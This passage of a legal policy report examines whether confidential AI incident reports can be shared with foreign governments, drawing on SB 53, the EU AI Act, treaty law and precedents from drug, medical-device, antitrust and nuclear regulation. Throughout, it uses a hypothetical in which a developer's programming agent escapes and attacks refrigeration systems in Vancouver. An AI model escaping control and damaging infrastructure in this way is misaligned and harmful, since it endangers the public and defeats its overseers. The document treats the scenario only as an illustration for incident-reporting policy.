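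These worries justify care with the full report, but they are a much weaker reason to withhold an alert, which doesn't need to include any of the sensitive information listed in the table. A government can also address some of these worries with narrow restrictions instead of a general ban. In 1978, when the US Congress opened pesticide safety data to the public, it prohibited the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from giving the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original owner's consent. A similar rule for incident reports could let a Canadian safety official read a report but not pass it to Cohere.

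Several laws also make exceptions for public safety. Under TRIPS, governments must protect undisclosed test data that companies submit to get new medicines and farm chemicals approved, but they may disclose it where "necessary to protect the public". The American pesticide law lets the EPA reveal even manufacturing processes if it determines that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. These exceptions do not apply to AI incident reports, but they show that legislators and trade negotiators have put safety ahead of secrecy in industries where trade secrets are very valuable.

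### What a promise of secrecy can cost

The pesticide law led to *Monsanto*, the main American case on whether a government must pay for revealing a company's secrets. Pesticide makers must give the EPA test data before they can sell their products in the United States, and Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing such data. It sued because the 1978 rules allowed the agency to publish health and safety data and to use Monsanto's data to assess other companies' products. Monsanto argued that this violated the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use.

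The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether disclosure was a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto had reason to expect under the law when it filed the data.

| When Monsanto filed | What the pesticide law then provided | Could later disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on disclosing health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An express promise not to disclose trade secrets | Yes |
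| After 30 September 1978 | Notice that the EPA could disclose most of this data | No |

The Trade Secrets Act was already in force in the first period, but the Court held that it did not guarantee companies confidentiality, since Congress could later authorize disclosure. Only the explicit guarantee in the second period gave Monsanto a constitutionally protected expectation of confidentiality.

Monsanto still could not stop the EPA, because the Court held that a company cannot get an injunction against a legally authorized taking for public use if it can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer with a valid takings claim against the federal government would therefore normally get money, perhaps years after Canada received the report. A better argument for blocking the transfer would be that no law authorized it. Claims against a state follow different procedures, so California could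 not be sure of the same result.

*Monsanto* gives legislators a strong reason to settle the rules on sharing before developers file reports. Suppose California amended SB 53 in 2028 to allow sharing with foreign governments. A developer that filed a report in 2029 would have known the terms. A developer that filed in 2027 could say it had relied on a public-records exemption, a list of American recipients and the state's invitation, on its official portal, to report "confidentially". The state would answer that the exemption only keeps reports from the public, and that the law always allowed some sharing with other governments. The state seems to have the better argument, but it could avoid the dispute by applying the new rule only to later reports and asking for consent to share older ones.

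The compensation might also be small. Monsanto complained that competitors could use its data, but a trade secret would lose little market value if Canada kept the report confidential and no rival saw it.

Developers have two good arguments that advance notice should not always defeat their claims. First, Monsanto received permission to sell a dangerous product in return for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that selling ordinary produce was not a special benefit of that kind. Developers do not need a license to train a frontier model, so they could argue that they received nothing in return for their secrets. Second, tobacco companies won a case despite knowing the rule in advance. In 2002, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required the companies to report each brand's ingredients and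 let the state publish them on health grounds.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has been less sympathetic. Oregon requires drug makers to report information about prices and can publish their trade secrets when that serves the public interest. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the court rejected a claim by the industry's trade group, PhRMA, that any use of this power would be an unconstitutional taking. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented on another issue, agreed on this one because Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, which made it unreasonable to expect absolute secrecy. PhRMA (2026) asked the Supreme Court in February to review the decision, arguing that on this reasoning a drug maker could never bring a takings claim. The case concerned the rule as a whole, so a company might still do better by challenging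 the release of a particular secret.

Incident reports should carry less risk than any of these examples, because the receiving government would not publish them. Sokhansanj (2026) similarly argues in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that SB 53 reduces the state's exposure to takings claims, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish and keeps those secrets out of the state's public reports. AB 2013, by contrast, requires publication and covers models that companies released before the law existed.

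### Would developers report less?

Sharing reports with foreign governments could defeat its own purpose if it led developers to report fewer incidents or describe them more vaguely. The evidence on this is indirect because it comes from companies that faced publication or a lawsuit rather than a confidential transfer to another government.

*Monsanto* contains some evidence that companies keep filing under disclosure rules. After the 1978 rules took effect, Monsanto expanded its research and continued to send data to the EPA. But it had to file to sell its pesticides in the United States, and the Supreme Court noted that a company could keep its data secret by selling only abroad. An AI developer doesn't gain permission to sell its model by reporting an incident, and if it hides the incident, it can keep selling until somebody finds out.

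AB 2013 is a more recent example. The day after it sued, xAI posted a brief disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue, but Sokhansanj describes their disclosures as high-level and general too, especially OpenAI's. None of the three companies appears to have published much. This shows how little a company can write when a legal duty leaves the level of detail open, but it doesn't prove that the companies were holding back to protect secrets, because the law requires only a "high-level summary".

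The preamble to the EU directive says that the risk of losing confidentiality in court often deters companies from suing over stolen trade secrets, though it cites no figures. The EU considered the problem serious enough to let judges restrict who sees the evidence and attends hearings, which suggests that legislators thought companies would sue if fewer people could see their secrets. Unlike suing, however, incident reporting is mandatory.

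These examples suggest that fear of disclosure would affect the content of mandatory reports more than their number. California asks for "a short and plain statement", so a company worried about disclosure could give very little detail. Companies would be most tempted to hide an incident altogether where the penalty is small. California's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

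A developer should worry less about foreign readers if it knows that its trade secrets won't be shared with them. If the law limits what Canada receives to the date, the harm and the affected systems, the developer has little reason to be vague about the cause when it reports an incident to California. If the law doesn't specify what will be shared, the developer's lawyers will probably assume that anyone might eventually read the whole report, and keep it vague.

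## Does an international agreement override a domestic confidentiality clause?

Some international agreements override a domestic confidentiality clause, but most would leave it in place. A treaty that American courts can apply directly would override California's recipient list, and a binding agreement concluded by the European Union would prevail over the AI Act. A summit announcement would not override either law. Even binding agreements often have exceptions that let a government withhold a report.

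### Breaking a treaty while obeying the law

Suppose a treaty requires the United States and Canada to send each other any report of an AI incident that injured people in both countries. The developer of the escaped programming agent files its report with the state office in Sacramento, which refuses to pass it on because SB 53 does not list Canada as a recipient.

The United States has now broken the treaty. Under Article 27 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a country may not use its "internal law as justification" for failing to perform a treaty. Article 29 adds that a treaty normally binds a country throughout its territory, so the United States could not excuse itself by saying that a state agency had the report.

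The official in Sacramento who withheld the report has still obeyed California law, and sending it might have been illegal. Article 27 governs relations between countries. It doesn't repeal SB 53 or give a state official a power that the legislature withheld. Canada could protest, demand compensation or go to an international court that both countries had agreed to use, but it could not rely on Article 27 to get a California judge to order the report's release.

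Article 46 contains a narrow exception for a country that joined a treaty in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but a confidentiality clause is not such a rule.

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. In *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress, Mulligan (2023) explains that American courts and the executive branch generally treat the convention as reflecting customary law on many matters, but also cites testimony that the Senate disagrees in important respects. The principle in Article 27 is hardly disputed. The practical question is what legal effect each kind of agreement has within the country that signed it.

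### Treaties in American courts

A treaty is "self-executing" if its terms show that the President and the Senate meant it to take effect as domestic law. According to Mulligan, such a treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, above state law and below the Constitution. Other treaties bind the United States under international law, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

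The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), also began with a failure to notify. A treaty on consular relations requires authorities who detain a foreigner to tell the detainee about the right to consular help and, if asked, to inform the consulate without delay. Texas sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder without telling him about this right. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated the treaty in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush then directed state courts to comply.

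The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, which executed Medellín in August 2008. Everyone agreed that the international judgment bound the United States. But the UN Charter provides only that each member "undertakes to comply" with such judgments, which the majority read as a promise that the government would act in the future. The President alone could not turn that promise into domestic law, because making law is the job of Congress.

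Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority had relied too heavily on treaty language that barely addressed the question. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but urged Texas to comply voluntarily. Oklahoma's governor had already commuted the death sentence of another of the 51 Mexicans, partly because of the international ruling. California could likewise honor a notification treaty by amending SB 53, even if no court could require it to.

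After *Medellín*, whether a court can apply a treaty's duty to notify without legislation from Congress depends heavily on how negotiators word it. If a treaty provides that the competent authority "shall, without delay, inform" the other country, a court could apply it directly. Stevens considered the consular treaty, which uses those words, to be self-executing. If the parties only "undertake to adopt measures" on notification, Congress would probably have to pass a law first.

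A self-executing treaty could override SB 53's recipient list and allow California to send the report to Canada. The treaty might not be able to require the state to do so, because the Constitution limits federal power to give orders to state officials, and the courts have not settled how far those limits apply to treaties. Under the simplest design, the state would give the report to the federal government, as SB 53 already allows, and federal officials would notify Canada. The Trade Secrets Act would not prevent this, because it bars only disclosures "not authorized by law" and the treaty would be law.

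Congress could later take that authority away. *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, explains that Congress can override an earlier treaty in domestic law, although this puts the United States in breach of the treaty. Courts therefore try to reconcile the statute with the treaty where they can. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act after such a treaty, a developer could argue that its need-to-know rule had ended sharing with Canada. A judge would probably look for a reading that preserved the treaty, for instance by treating the Canadian official as someone with a need to know. The word "personnel" would make that reading difficult.

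A treaty that needed legislation would not change SB 53 or the Trade Secrets Act until Congress passed that legislation. The treaty would still bind the United States, and the President could carry it out by other lawful means. Federal officials could ask the developer for consent, send Canada an alert without confidential information, or use the cybersecurity agency's power to work with foreign partners.

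### Agreements the President makes alone

Presidents usually make executive agreements rather than treaties, which need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Executive agreements bind the United States internationally, but their domestic effect is less clear than that of treaties, as Justia's *The Domestic Obligation of Executive Agreements* notes.

The main precedent on state law is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). In 1999 California ordered insurers doing business there to disclose every policy that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could claim unpaid money. President Bill Clinton preferred voluntary settlements, and in 2000 the United States and Germany agreed on a fund of 10 billion German marks for victims of German companies. Clinton's administration promised its "best efforts" to get states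 to respect the fund.

The Supreme Court struck down California's law five to four. The agreements did not mention overriding state law, but the majority found a clear conflict between California's threats and the President's preference for persuasion. It also wrote that valid executive agreements can override state law just as treaties can. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the dissenters, would have upheld the law because no agreement or formal statement of policy disapproved of state disclosure laws.

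A president might therefore be able to override SB 53's recipient list by signing an agreement with Canada. *Garamendi* suggests the case would be fairly easy if the agreement expressly overrode state laws like SB 53. But in *Medellín* the Court described the earlier cases on executive agreements as narrow. They concerned the settlement of financial claims, which presidents had done for 200 years with the acquiescence of Congress. Presidents have no comparable tradition of sending companies' accident reports abroad.

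Without an express preemption clause, a conflict would also be hard to find. SB 53 already lets California give reports to the federal government, so the President could keep a promise to share them with Canada without overriding the state law. California has a stronger interest here than it had in *Garamendi*, since SB 53 concerns dangers to its own residents rather than insurance sold in Europe more than half a century earlier.

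An executive agreement is even less likely to override a federal statute. In *Medellín*, the Court repeated that the President's power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on seed potatoes because the President had not followed the procedure Congress had set for restricting imports. The government could argue that an agreement with Canada on AI incidents doesn't conflict with the Trade Secrets Act, because the agreement itself makes the disclosure "authorized by law". That argument would be difficult to make after *Chrysler*, in which the Court looked for authority from Congress.

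Congress can solve this problem by approving an agreement in a statute, but it doesn't always give such agreements domestic legal effect. The statute approving the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, gives no effect to any term inconsistent with federal law. It also allows only the federal government to sue to invalidate a state law for conflicting with the agreement. The USMCA could therefore require the United States to notify Canada of AI incidents without overriding the Trade Secrets Act.

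Political commitments, such as joint statements and most memoranda of understanding, are weaker still. Mulligan writes that they "do not modify existing legal authorities", although ignoring them can have political consequences. A federal lawyer might cite such a commitment as evidence of the President's foreign policy, since the majority in *Garamendi* also relied on officials' statements. But those statements supported binding agreements, and a court would be unlikely to set aside SB 53 because of a joint statement alone.

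| Instrument | Does failing to notify break international law? | Effect on SB 53's recipient list | Effect on the Trade Secrets Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-executing treaty | Yes | Overrides it where the two conflict | Authorizes the disclosures it requires |
| Treaty that needs legislation | Yes | None until Congress acts | None until Congress acts |
| Executive agreement on the President's own authority | Yes | Could override it if the conflict is clear | Probably none |
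| Political commitment | No | None | None |

### Agreements that bind the European Union

The Court of Justice ranks international agreements that the EU concludes below the EU's founding treaties but above its regulations and directives. Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, these agreements bind both the EU institutions and the member states, so the institutions cannot escape an agreement by passing a regulation that contradicts it. The Court also interprets EU legislation consistently with these agreements as far as possible.

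A binding agreement with Canada could remove several of the obstacles in Article 78 of the EU AI Act. Article 78(5) allows confidential information to go abroad only to regulatory authorities. If the agreement required the AI Office to send serious incident reports to the Canadian foreign ministry, it would override that limit.

An agreement would also help with the ambiguous fourth paragraph, which preserves the Commission's "rights or obligations" on warnings. A treaty duty to warn Canada would be such an obligation, so the AI Office would no longer have to infer one from the phrase "cross-border cooperation".

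The EU's founding treaties would still limit an agreement. They contain the general duty of professional secrecy, so negotiators could not abolish it for Canada. They could only allow reports to pass between officials who all had to keep them secret. In 2017 the Court of Justice blocked a draft agreement on sharing airline passenger data with Canada because parts of it violated fundamental rights. Incident reports would normally contain much less personal data, but a developer might raise similar objections about its business secrets.

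Canada also might not be able to enforce its rights in an EU court. The Court of Justice applies an agreement directly only if the agreement's nature allows this and the relevant term is clear and unconditional. CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, rules out its direct use in domestic courts. Commission officials would still have to follow a similar agreement on incidents, but if they didn't, Canada would probably have to use that agreement's dispute procedure.

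An informal administrative arrangement between the AI Office and a Canadian agency has no such rank, because the Union has not concluded it as an international agreement. It could not add the foreign ministry to the recipients that Article 78 permits. But if it gave a strong enough guarantee of secrecy, it could serve as the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires, and the AI Office could then share reports with a Canadian regulator under the AI Act itself.

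Even an informal arrangement may require the Commission to get approval from the member states in the Council. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding document with Switzerland on Swiss financial contributions, because the Council had not approved the text. An arrangement that committed the EU to a policy on warning foreign governments would probably need that approval, though one limited to technical contacts might not.

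### Exceptions that let a government say nothing

A treaty can outrank every confidentiality clause in a country and still produce no notifications, because negotiators often include a right to withhold information.

The most common exception concerns security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, one of the WTO's basic treaties, lets a member withhold information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". The words "it considers" leave the judgment largely to the government that holds the information. The EU's founding treaty has a similar exception, so a member state can withhold security information even from EU institutions.

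International courts check that governments use these exceptions in good faith, but this may not achieve much. In 2008 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute over a French investigation into the death of a French judge in Djibouti. Djibouti had asked for the case file under a legal assistance treaty, which allowed a country to refuse if it considered that helping would harm its security or other essential interests. France refused because the file contained intelligence material. The court accepted that this reason fell within the exception. It ruled for Djibouti only on France's failure to explain the refusal, and Djibouti did not get the file.

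A government could make the same argument about a frontier model. A report on how the agent escaped might also reveal how to attack the developer, and a security agency could easily describe preventing that as an essential interest. The argument for using the exception is less convincing when the report warns that a program is attacking refrigeration systems in Vancouver.

Trade agreements also protect source code, but these protections have limited relevance to incident reports because they restrict what governments demand from companies, and an ordinary report contains no code. The USMCA forbids a government from demanding source code from another member's company as a condition for selling software. It makes an exception for regulators that need the code for a specific investigation, provided they protect it from unauthorized disclosure. A Canadian regulator investigating the Vancouver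 leak could therefore ask the San Francisco developer for code, if Canadian law gave it that power. The USMCA rule would matter more if a government wanted to pass on code it had collected during its investigation.

Article 32.7 of the USMCA, on confidential information, is much broader. Under it, the agreement does not require a country to supply information if disclosure would violate its law, impede law enforcement, go against the public interest or harm companies' legitimate commercial interests.

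Suppose the three countries added a duty to the USMCA to notify each other of every serious AI incident within 24 hours, and left Article 32.7 as it is. After the ammonia leaks, Canada asks Washington for the developer's account of the escape. The United States could refuse for any of these reasons:

- the Trade Secrets Act forbids the disclosure;
- the FBI is investigating the incident;
- publicity might help someone repeat the attack;
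- the developer would lose business to a Canadian competitor.

Any one of them would be enough. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention would not help Canada, because the United States would be relying on an exception in the treaty and not just on its own law. If Congress later passed a stricter secrecy law, the duty to notify would shrink without anyone amending the treaty. Little would clearly remain beyond a duty to pass on facts that are already public or that nobody minds sharing.

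Countries apply the notification rules of the consular treaty in *Medellín* in conformity with their own laws, but only if those laws "enable full effect to be given" to the purposes of the rules. Under an agreement with similar wording, the United States could use its secrecy law to decide how to protect a warning to Canada, but it would have trouble using that law to justify sending no warning.

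### What this means for the US-China channel

The channel that the United States and China announced in September appears to be a political commitment rather than a treaty. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between countries governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document's title doesn't determine whether it is one. In 1978 the International Court of Justice said that even an unsigned communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers gave to journalists could in principle be a binding agreement. The court considered the wording and circumstances and decided that the communiqué did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute before it.

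The wording of the US-China announcement also suggests that it is not a binding agreement. The two governments described the channel in separate texts, the American one being the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and in each quoted passage the governments agree only "to establish a bilateral communication channel". Neither passage includes a procedure for settling disputes about the channel, as a binding agreement often would.

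ABC News reported that the governments agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communications, but its account mentions no such document for AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written shortly before the fact sheet appeared, says the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". The fact sheet then announced a channel but no formal agreement.

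Even if a court considered it binding, the announcement would require the two governments to set up a channel but not to send anything through it. It therefore gives American officials no new power to share a developer's report. SB 53's recipient list, the Trade Secrets Act and China's rules on state secrets all apply as they did before the summit. An American official could tell Beijing that a model was attacking industrial equipment, but would need the developer's consent or authority from some other law to explain how the model had escaped. If the official stayed silent, China could complain that the United States had ignored the spirit of the summit, but could not cite a treaty.

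The United States and China may still write detailed rules for the channel. Since 2023, federal law has generally required the State Department to report significant non-binding arrangements to Congress, so legislators should see such rules even if they aren't called a treaty. A binding executive agreement would make failing to share a report a breach of international law. But if President Trump signed it without Congress, it probably would not override the Trade Secrets Act. An American official with a confidential report about a runaway model might then have to choose between breaking the agreement with China and risking prosecution at home.

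## How do other regulated fields share confidential reports across borders?

Regulators in older fields have had decades to work out which company secrets they may share with foreign governments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send foreign governments confidential files on medicines, device regulators exchange reports on dangerous products, and American antitrust agencies can share evidence with foreign counterparts. A 1986 treaty requires countries to warn each other about nuclear accidents. None of these arrangements covers AI, and governments have used some much more than others. The law that lets American antitrust agencies share evidence has the most elaborate safeguards, but it seems to have led to only one agreement in more than thirty years.

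### Medicines: commercial information and trade secrets

The FDA's basic rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), or 21 CFR 20.89, gives a message to a foreign official the same status as a message to any member of the public. Another FDA rule generally requires the agency to make a record available to everyone once it has given it to one member of the public. Without an exception, the FDA could not send a file to Canada's health department and still keep it secret in the United States. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder writes that until 1993 the FDA shared nothing it considered confidential with foreign regulators.

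The agency amended the regulation that year, and a copy on FindLaw shows it still in force in January 2025. It now lets the FDA give "confidential commercial information" to foreign officials who do the same kind of work. The foreign agency must first state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to release anything until the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms that the information is no longer confidential. The FDA then needs one of three reasons to share:

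- the company has agreed in writing;
- it would serve public health for the foreign government to have information about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality, or about an investigation;
- a foreign scientist is visiting the FDA for a joint review or training, and the FDA keeps physical control of the information.

The public-health reason is the most relevant to AI incidents because it does not require the company's consent. An FDA official who learns that a drug is injuring people can tell the Canadian government even if the manufacturer objects.

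The regulation treats trade secrets about manufacturing methods and processes differently. Foreign officials other than the visiting scientists may receive them only with the company's express written permission. The FDA could not remove this limit by itself, because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits officials from revealing such secrets.

Congress created another route in 2012. Section 708(c) of the Act lets the FDA give these trade secrets to a foreign government without the company's consent, but only after a certification that the government has the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. Only the FDA Commissioner or a more senior official may make that certification. The foreign government must also agree in writing to keep the secrets confidential until the company permits their release or the US health secretary declares a relevant public health emergency.

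Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may pass on information about a factory inspection if the foreign government could have obtained it anyway and will use it only for civil regulation. It may also share information if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a drug will probably cause serious harm or death, even if nobody has been hurt yet. In that case, it must share the information as part of an investigation or to alert the foreign government that one may be needed.

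In the invented incident, similar rules would let an American regulator tell Canada which systems the escaped programming agent was attacking, even without the developer's consent. The developer's method of training its agents resembles a manufacturing process, so the regulator would need consent or a certification before sharing the developer's description of it.

The FDA's rules also address two problems that American AI laws leave open. Sharing a record with a foreign government under the regulation does not oblige the FDA to release it to the public. California has no equally clear protection for an incident report that it gives to a foreign official. Section 708(b) also exempts from FOIA certain drug information that foreign governments supply in confidence. This exemption requires a written agreement and lasts for the agreed period, or 36 months if the agreement doesn't specify one,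 though other exemptions may still apply afterwards. Canada could therefore find out how long the exemption would last before it sent the FDA a warning.

The FDA has used this system widely. Its *Confidentiality Commitments*, in a copy archived in February 2022, lists more than 100 written commitments on medicines, food, devices and other products. Canada alone has eight entries, covering different agencies and products. China and Russia have none, and India has only a limited one on food. The FDA therefore has no such commitment on drugs with China or India, which make many of the ingredients in American medicines and so are among the countries it would have most reason to ask about factory problems.

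The number of commitments also doesn't show how often the FDA shares information. According to FDA's *International Arrangements*, a commitment must be in place before the agency can share non-public information, but it never requires either side to share it. A general cooperation agreement is not enough to allow this sharing. Many of the commitments probably don't cover trade secrets, because sharing those requires the Commissioner's certification. The FDA says the British medicines regulator has this certification.

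Zuckerman Spaeder complains that the FDA built an extensive process for checking whether other countries can keep information confidential. These checks are reasonable before an agency shares a manufacturing secret, but they take time, and an agency that has not finished them before an accident can share very little afterwards.

International organizations have more trouble getting information from the FDA than national regulators do. The regulation counts staff of some international bodies as foreign officials, and the FDA's list includes six entries for the World Health Organization. But according to the FDA's summary of a rule it issued in 2000, these bodies may receive confidential commercial information only if the company consents. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions similar to the FDA's, so a UN agency for AI incidents would face a similar problem.

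### Medical devices: one form and two mailing lists

Medical device regulators have a system that looks more like an AI incident channel. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a group of national authorities that coordinates rules on products such as pacemakers and diagnostic tests. Its members exchange "National Competent Authority Reports", which an authority writes itself after learning of a problem from manufacturers, hospitals or its own data.

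Each authority needs permission under its own law to share reports through the exchange, because the exchange itself creates no legal power to share. The current guidance, IMDRF's *Medical Devices* (2025), sets out the criteria and the form. The FDA, for instance, relies on its confidentiality commitments, including one from 2007 that specifically covers this exchange with the European Union.

An authority should send a report when a device has caused, or is highly likely to cause, an unexpected and serious threat to public health. Deaths and serious injuries count, as do events that would probably kill or injure someone if they happened again. An authority can also report a worrying trend or ask whether others have seen the same fault. Single incidents qualify only if they have a clear implication for public health. One example in the guidance is an HIV test that gives false negatives and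 is used worldwide, sometimes to screen donated blood.

These criteria are meant to catch problems before they lead to a recall. They would suit the escaped agent, since one escape can threaten many places. They would also include some near misses that the American state laws do not cover, such as an agent that disabled refrigeration in an empty warehouse.

The form has 28 numbered fields, including the product's name and model, the manufacturer, the software version, a description of what happened and whether the investigation is complete. The authority can add questions and a deadline for answers. The form must not include anything that identifies a patient.

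The authority must also mark the report as confidential or non-confidential. It may send a confidential report only to members with which it has a confidentiality arrangement, while a non-confidential report goes to every member. Even non-confidential reports are not public. Recipients may use them to assess the risk but may not release any of the contents without permission from the authority that wrote the report.

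Manufacturers cannot veto a report, but the guidance suggests letting them comment on a copy before it goes out, mainly to check the technical details. Recipients may not contact the manufacturer unless the authority that wrote the report agrees, even if they want to act against the product in their own country. A similar rule for AI incidents could be dangerous when events move fast, because Canadian engineers might need to reach the developer while the American official whose consent they needed was asleep.

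One rule makes an exception to the split between the two lists. If a report concerns a critical threat and any authority takes measures against the manufacturer, all participants should be told of the measures through the secretariat, even if the report itself was confidential. A country outside the confidential group would then learn that another government had acted, but might not learn why.

### How often do device regulators use the exchange?

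The exchange began in 1999 and worked poorly at first. *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme* (Hansson, 2017) describes a 2012 review that found uneven participation, bad timing, confidentiality restrictions and problems with the type and detail of information. In a survey presented by the IMDRF (2013), regulators found the exchange useful but complained that reports came too late and mostly concerned manufacturers' corrective actions.

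The forum relaunched the exchange with a pilot in October 2015, using tighter criteria and a new form. Members shared 16 reports in four months, according to the IMDRF (2016). All participants considered the exchange useful, but they had signed too few bilateral confidentiality arrangements, which limited what they could send.

By September 2016 the members had issued 26 reports, eight of which broke the rules. *National Competent Authority Report Exchange Programme* (Roche, 2016) found that 56% of the reports in circulation were confidential, as were 80% of those from outside the EU. Hansson reported that a year later the members had issued a total of 38 reports and exchanged 29. That is little more than one exchange a month, while the FDA alone was receiving hundreds of thousands of device reports a year.

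The low number is not necessarily a failure, since the criteria are meant to admit only the most serious problems, and twenty-nine early warnings could have prevented many injuries. But the members thought the missing arrangements were limiting the number of reports, and they kept trying to sign more arrangements. Later totals are hard to find, although the secretariat is supposed to publish statistics.

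China was not among the participants in the device exchange in 2017, but the 2025 guidance lists it alongside the United States, 24 other countries and the European Commission. This makes the exchange especially relevant to the US-China channel. If the FDA still has no confidentiality commitment with a Chinese agency, it can't send China confidential device reports, but China receives the non-confidential ones.

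### Competition law: a detailed statute and one known agreement

The U.S. Congress's *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994* (1994) lets the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) give foreign competition authorities evidence from their investigations, a more explicit power than the FDA has. They can also open an investigation at a foreign authority's request, even if the conduct was legal in the United States. The Attorney General can ask a court to order witnesses to testify, and none of these steps requires the company's consent.

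The power applies only under a written agreement, which must contain a long list of promises. The foreign authority has to:

- offer comparable help in return;
- protect the evidence at least as well as American law does;
- use it only to enforce competition law, unless American officials approve another important law enforcement purpose;
- return the evidence and all copies when the case ends;
- promptly tell the United States about any leak.

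American officials must tell whoever supplied the evidence if it leaks. If the foreign authority doesn't limit the damage and prevent another leak, the agreement ends. The Justice Department must publish each proposed agreement for public comment at least 45 days before signing it, so companies know in advance where their information could go.

Even under an agreement, officials must decide for each request whether the foreign authority can and will keep the evidence confidential, and whether sharing it serves the American public interest. One factor they must consider is whether the foreign state has a "proprietary interest" that could benefit, for example because it owns a competitor. Companies cannot challenge these decisions in court, but they could still sue over the sharing of material that the Act excludes, which includes classified material, most grand jury evidence and the filings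 that companies must make before large mergers.

The FTC expected the Act to make a large difference. In an FTC announcement of an agreement with Australia, its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, said that the inability to share confidential information had "severely limited" cooperation before the Act. That agreement, recorded in the Federal Register's *Notice of Agreement entered into by the Government of the United States* (1999), appears to be the only one under the Act.

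### Why did other countries stay away?

Part of the reason is that a partner country needs a law that lets it give the United States comparable help, and many countries strictly limit what their competition authorities may share. Australia already had such a law. Treasurer Peter Costello's announcement, *Competition Enforcement Assistance Agreement with United States*, refers to mutual assistance legislation in both countries.

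The terms also put some countries off. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review competition law, pointed to the clause on using evidence for other law enforcement purposes. Foreign governments worried that evidence they supplied for an antitrust case could be used in a different kind of prosecution. Some potential partners apparently read the clause as permitting such uses, though Congress wrote it to control them.

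Agencies also found that they could do a lot without an agreement under the Act. *Sharing is caring* (2013), by the law firm KWM, explains that American agencies had ordinary cooperation agreements with nine jurisdictions. Under these and other arrangements, they could share their own facts and opinions with foreign authorities, such as the existence of an investigation and how they defined the market, but generally not confidential information that companies had given them.

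Antitrust authorities often ask a company for a waiver that lets named authorities discuss its confidential documents. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission published a model waiver for mergers and civil cases in September 2013. Waivers matter most in mergers, because the International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994 doesn't let the agencies share the filings that companies must make before large mergers. Even Australia can't receive those filings under its agreement with the United States.

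Companies planning a merger have a good reason to sign a confidentiality waiver. They usually need approval in several countries, and authorities that can share information are more likely to decide quickly and ask for compatible changes. Companies suspected of fixing prices have much less to gain, unless they have already confessed in return for leniency.

An AI developer could be in either position. If its escaped agent were still spreading through servers in Vancouver, it might gladly sign a waiver to get Canadian help. If the agent had stopped and nobody in Canada knew who had built it, the developer's lawyers would probably advise against signing.

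### Nuclear accidents: a duty to tell the neighbors

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) is the only one of these precedents that requires one government to warn another. Countries adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, and it entered into force a month later. The Soviet Union had disclosed the disaster only after Swedish monitors detected the fallout. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to the convention, including four international organizations. The United States, China and Russia are parties.

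The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected. This first message has to cover only what happened, when it happened and, where appropriate, the exact location.

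More detail must follow promptly. The convention lists eight kinds of facts:

1. the time, place and nature of the accident;
2. the facility or activity involved;
3. the known or assumed cause and the likely development, so far as they matter for the release across the border;
4. the general characteristics of the release;
5. the weather and water conditions needed to predict where it will go;
6. the results of environmental monitoring;
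7. the protective measures taken or planned outside the site;
8. how the release will probably behave over time.

The list focuses on what people in the neighboring country need to know to protect themselves. The limit on the third item matters most for trade secrets. A country has to explain the cause only where the explanation helps predict the release, so it can leave out most of a reactor's design. Under the same rule, a country reporting an AI incident would have to explain how an agent spreads but could leave out how its developer trains it.

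Unlike the trade agreements with broad exceptions for domestic law, the convention has no exception for trade secrets, national security or information that domestic law protects, and it gives the company that runs the reactor no say. The recipient may use the detailed information "without restriction" unless the sender provided it in confidence. Marking information as confidential therefore limits how the recipient may use it, but the sender must still supply it.

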